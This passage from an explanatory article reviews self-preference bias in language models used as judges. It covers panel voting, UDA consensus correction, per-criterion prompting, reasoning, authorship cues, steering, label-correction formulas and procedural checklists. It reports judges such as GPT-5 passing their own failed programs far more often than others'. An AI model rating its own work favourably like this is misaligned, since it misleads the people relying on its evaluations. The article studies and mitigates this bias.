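The four falls are statistically significant, but Qwen's small rise is not. The panel still wrongly passed GPT-5's failed tests about four times as often as those of unrelated models. Self-preference may not be the cause, because GPT-5 has only one vote, so at least two other judges must have made the same mistake each time. GPT-5's bugs may be hard to spot and Gemma's easy to spot, which would explain the panel's ratio of 0.41 for Gemma without any bias against it. Comparing panels with and without GPT-5 on GPT-5's programs would show how much its own vote contributes.

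The benefit was less clear on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 1.12 to 0.97, but none of the five changes was significant.

Real judges' errors are correlated. Pombal and colleagues looked at LiveCodeBench tests that every model's program had failed, so the correct verdict was always "fail". The judges agreed more than chance would predict on which of these programs to pass. Their chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.15 on LiveCodeBench and 0.31 on IFEval, although the IFEval figure covers only five instructions.

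Shared mistakes limit how much voting can reduce errors. Suppose half of each judge's 20% error rate comes from bugs that every judge misses, and the other half is independent. The panel of five then wrongly passes about 11% of failed tests, instead of the 6% it would pass if all errors were independent, and adding more judges cannot bring that below 10%.

It is unclear how best to choose the judges for a panel. Pombal and colleagues write that accurate judges reduce self-preference the most and that mixing model families helps less. They base this on a regression over all 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges. But the regression predicts the average of the judges' individual self-preference ratios, not the panel's ratio after a vote. Its result also contradicts their claim about accuracy, since panels with more accurate judges had higher average ratios.

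Disagreement within a panel can still serve as a warning. Removing the IFEval criteria on which judges agreed least reduced self-preference. This doesn't catch mistakes the judges share, and it may remove difficult but useful criteria.

### Pulling each judge towards the consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, try to correct individual judges without human labels. Ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered the same questions and then judged pairs of the answers. Each judge's verdicts give every model an Elo score, which changes after each comparison:

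new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result depends on the two models' current scores, and K sets how much one comparison counts. If the two models have equal scores, the expected result is 0.5, so with K = 32 the winner gains 16 points.

UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment) changes this calculation in three steps:

1. It converts the two answers, and the judge's own answer to the same question, into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are.
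2. A small neural network uses these similarities to choose a new K and to replace the 1 or 0 with a value in between. If the winning answer closely resembles the judge's own, the network might choose K = 10 and a result of 0.7, so the winner gains only 2 points.
3. Training adjusts the network until each judge's scores are close to the consensus, which is the average of all ten judges' original scores.

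The published algorithm doesn't show where the judge's vote enters the adjusted score, so the exact calculation is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 500 Arena-Hard questions and tested it on 100 new questions with human preference labels. The spread between the judges' scores fell by 63%, and their average correlation with the human scores rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The plain average of all ten judges' scores did better, with a correlation of 0.89, so UDA is mainly useful to someone who can run only one judge. Each correlation covers just ten models, so all these figures have wide margins of error.

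Judges can agree more with each other while becoming less accurate. When the researchers removed the information about the judge's own answer, agreement between the judges rose slightly, but their correlation with the human scores fell to 0.51, lower than before any correction.

UDA can make an accurate judge worse, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose three judges overrate a model by 0, 60 and 120 points. The consensus is 60 points too high, and moving each judge's score halfway towards it leaves errors of 30, 60 and 90. The total is still 180, because the first judge's error grows by 30 points and the third's shrinks by 30. If the errors are instead 0, −60 and +90, the same step leaves +5, −25 and +50, and their total size falls from 150 to 80. A consensus therefore helps when judges err in opposite directions. If most of them share a bias, such as one towards longer answers, UDA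 may reinforce it.

### Judging one quality at a time

A judge that favours an answer's style may also overrate its accuracy. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues prompted judges to compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before making a final choice. In tests on the four judges that most strongly favoured their own answers, the prompt reduced that bias by 31.5% on average.

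Much of that average comes from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose score fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The other three judges improved by about 19% on average if the 31.5% is the mean of the four judges' percentage drops, or by only about 10% if it is the percentage drop in their mean score.

It is also unclear what caused the improvement. Yang and colleagues write that a majority vote across the five qualities decides the verdict. But under the prompt they print, the judge must make a final decision "based on overall quality" and output only one letter, so a judge that follows the prompt never writes down its five choices. The prompt also includes a statement that the procedure reduces bias, and that statement might itself affect the verdict.

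A judge with a lower score hasn't necessarily become fairer either, because the score also falls when a judge reverses its choice more often after the answers are swapped. Yang and colleagues report that the judges could still identify clearly better answers about as well as before. All four judges had favoured their own answers, so the test doesn't show whether the prompt would help a judge such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose other models' answers too often.

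### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking a judge to reason first should help if its errors come from judging too quickly. Roytburg and colleagues note that Chen, Wei and colleagues found less self-preference with this method, and repeated the test with proxy responses as a control. The table shows the percentage of votes for a wrong answer over a correct one in some of their MATH500 results.

| Judge | Own wrong answer, no reasoning | Own wrong answer, reasoning | Proxy response, no reasoning | Proxy response, reasoning |
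|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9 | 16.2 | 37.6 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4 | 29.4 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7 | 46.6 | 40.3 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.7 | 45.9 | 38.5 | 27.5 |

Reasoning helped Llama 3.1 8B reject wrong answers, both its own and other models'. The two Qwen judges got better at rejecting other models' wrong answers, but Qwen2.5 7B barely improved at rejecting its own, and Qwen2.5 14B got worse. Their excess preference for their own answers therefore rose, from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5 7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5 14B. The comparison is rough because the numbers of cases differ. For Qwen2.5 14B, there were 28 without reasoning and 122 with it. Roytburg and colleagues also found more self-preference with reasoning on MMLU overall.

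Repeated mistakes would explain this pattern. When a judge reasons about a mathematics problem, it solves the problem again, and if it repeats its original mistake, it reaches the same wrong answer. The reasoning then makes it more confident in that answer and better at rejecting different ones, including other models' wrong answers.

Other tests also give little reason to rely on reasoning to reduce bias. Yang and colleagues found that asking judges to explain themselves first sometimes slightly increased self-preference. On IFEval, more reasoning effort did not lower the self-preference of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it raised Sonnet's ratio for its own family from 1.10 to between 1.40 and 1.53. Reasoning can still make a judge more accurate overall, as it did for Sonnet, so it may be worth using for accuracy.

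### Traces of the author

If a judge favours text that it identifies as its own, hiding the author should reduce this bias. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the judges' ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they identified as theirs and 0.72 for their own programs that they didn't. This fits the recognition explanation, but a judge might also identify a program as its own because it rates the program as correct.

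Attempts to hide or discount authorship have had limited success. After two words were replaced, most of the judges tested chose wrong answers only a few points less often. Telling hiring models to ignore the source worked well for only one of three models. Removing names may not always help. According to Zhang and colleagues, Koo and colleagues found that large models favoured their own answers less when they saw the models' real names, while small models favoured theirs more.

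A more direct approach is steering, which changes the judge's internal activity, as Ackerman and Panickssery did with Llama 3. *Breaking the Mirror* used steering to suppress self-preference, but the effect was unstable. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so most users can't apply it to commercial judges.

Steering can reduce harmful votes and still make a judge less accurate overall. In the earlier example, a judge correctly votes for itself in 54 of the 60 pairs it should win and wrongly in 18 of the 40 it should lose, so it gets 76 of the 100 pairs right. If steering lowers both rates by 40 percentage points, the judge votes for itself in 30 of the 60 and 2 of the 40. Its harmful rate falls from 45% to 5%, but it gets only 68 pairs right. Roytburg and colleagues add that steering may act on the wrong cause if researchers develop it from cases where the judge would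 have favoured a wrong answer from any author.

### Correcting totals with human labels

Often a researcher needs only a total, such as the share of a party's statements that are hostile. A sample of human labels can then correct the total without fixing each label. The correction uses the extractor's sensitivity, the share of hostile statements it catches, and its specificity, the share of harmless statements it labels correctly. Its reported rate combines hostile statements it catches with false alarms:

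observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the two-party example, the extractor reported 22% for Party A and 18% for Party B. Its specificity was 0.95 for both, but its sensitivity was 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B. The formula corrects both figures to 20% (0.17 / 0.85 for A and 0.13 / 0.65 for B), which removes the false gap.

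The error rates must be measured on the same kind of text that the total covers. If the researcher measured sensitivity on both parties together and used the average of 0.80, the formula would give 22.7% for A and 17.3% for B, and the false gap would grow from 4 points to 5.3.

The formula is also unstable when the extractor is barely better than chance. With sensitivity of 0.55 and specificity of 0.50, the denominator is 0.05, so a one-point error in the observed rate moves the estimate by 20 points. The formula can also give a negative rate if the extractor reports fewer hostile statements than its false alarms alone should produce.

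A simpler method, the basic form of what statisticians call prediction-powered inference, compares human and model labels directly on a random sample:

corrected rate = model's rate on all texts + (human rate − model's rate on the sample)

Suppose people label 200 random statements from each party. In A's sample they find 40 hostile statements and the model finds 44, so A's rate falls from 22% to 20%. In B's sample they find 40 and the model finds 36, so B's rate rises from 18% to 20%.

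In real samples, which vary by chance, the corrected gap would have a standard error of about 2.8 points with 10,000 statements and 200 human labels per party. The standard error would be about 3.6 points with the sensitivity formula and 4.0 with the human labels alone. Using the model's labels therefore halves the number of human labels needed for a given precision. But a standard error of 2.8 points is still too large to rule out a real gap of four points, so a study of small differences needs many more than 200 human labels per party.

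Both methods treat the human labels as correct. But party names also influenced the human coders in the experiment that Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated, so the people who label the sample shouldn't see those names.

The same corrections work for a judge's pass rates. But each model being judged needs its own sample, because a judge such as GPT-5 misses far more failures in its own work than in the work of other models.

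### A procedure for a judge

1. Use a program for every criterion that code can check. Running the tests would have caught the failures that GPT-5 missed in its own code.
2. Choose judges that are unrelated to the models being tested, including through training data. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, teacher models mostly rated their own students higher than other teachers did.
3. Remove authors' names and any mention of what the verdict will cause. Both can shift a model's answers, as Chae and colleagues found for labels and Betley and colleagues for a charity bet.
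4. Ask about separate criteria or request a score where possible, because Pombal and colleagues found the most self-preference in pairwise comparisons. If pairs are necessary, show them in both orders and report how often the choice reverses.
5. Use judges from several families, and leave out the vote of any judge related to the model that wrote the answer. When Pombal and colleagues removed the GPT family's vote from their medical reference verdicts, GPT-5's measured ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, so its family's vote had hidden part of the bias.
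6. Have people judge a random sample of each model's answers before they see any model's verdict, since reading GPT-4's reasoning made some raters in the study by Zheng and colleagues willing to change their choice.

### A procedure for an extractor

1. Fix the model, the prompt and the definition of each label before looking at any results. With enough combinations to choose from, Baumann and colleagues could make almost any false effect look significant.
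2. Ask for the exact sentence that contains the answer, then for the answer. Sun and colleagues found that a model's own beliefs interfered much less when it only had to copy a sentence.
3. Record what the document claims separately from any doubt about whether it is true. Most of the responses collected by Luo and colleagues left such doubts out.
4. Remove names that a reader doesn't need to understand the text. A party's name alone changed labels in the experiment by Vallejo Vera and Driggers.
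5. Check each summarised claim against the source for the quantity, the group studied and the tense. Asking for accuracy in the prompt is no substitute, as Peters and Chin-Yee found.
6. Have people label a random sample from every group in the comparison, and correct each group's total separately. In the two-party example, a shared correction made the false gap wider.
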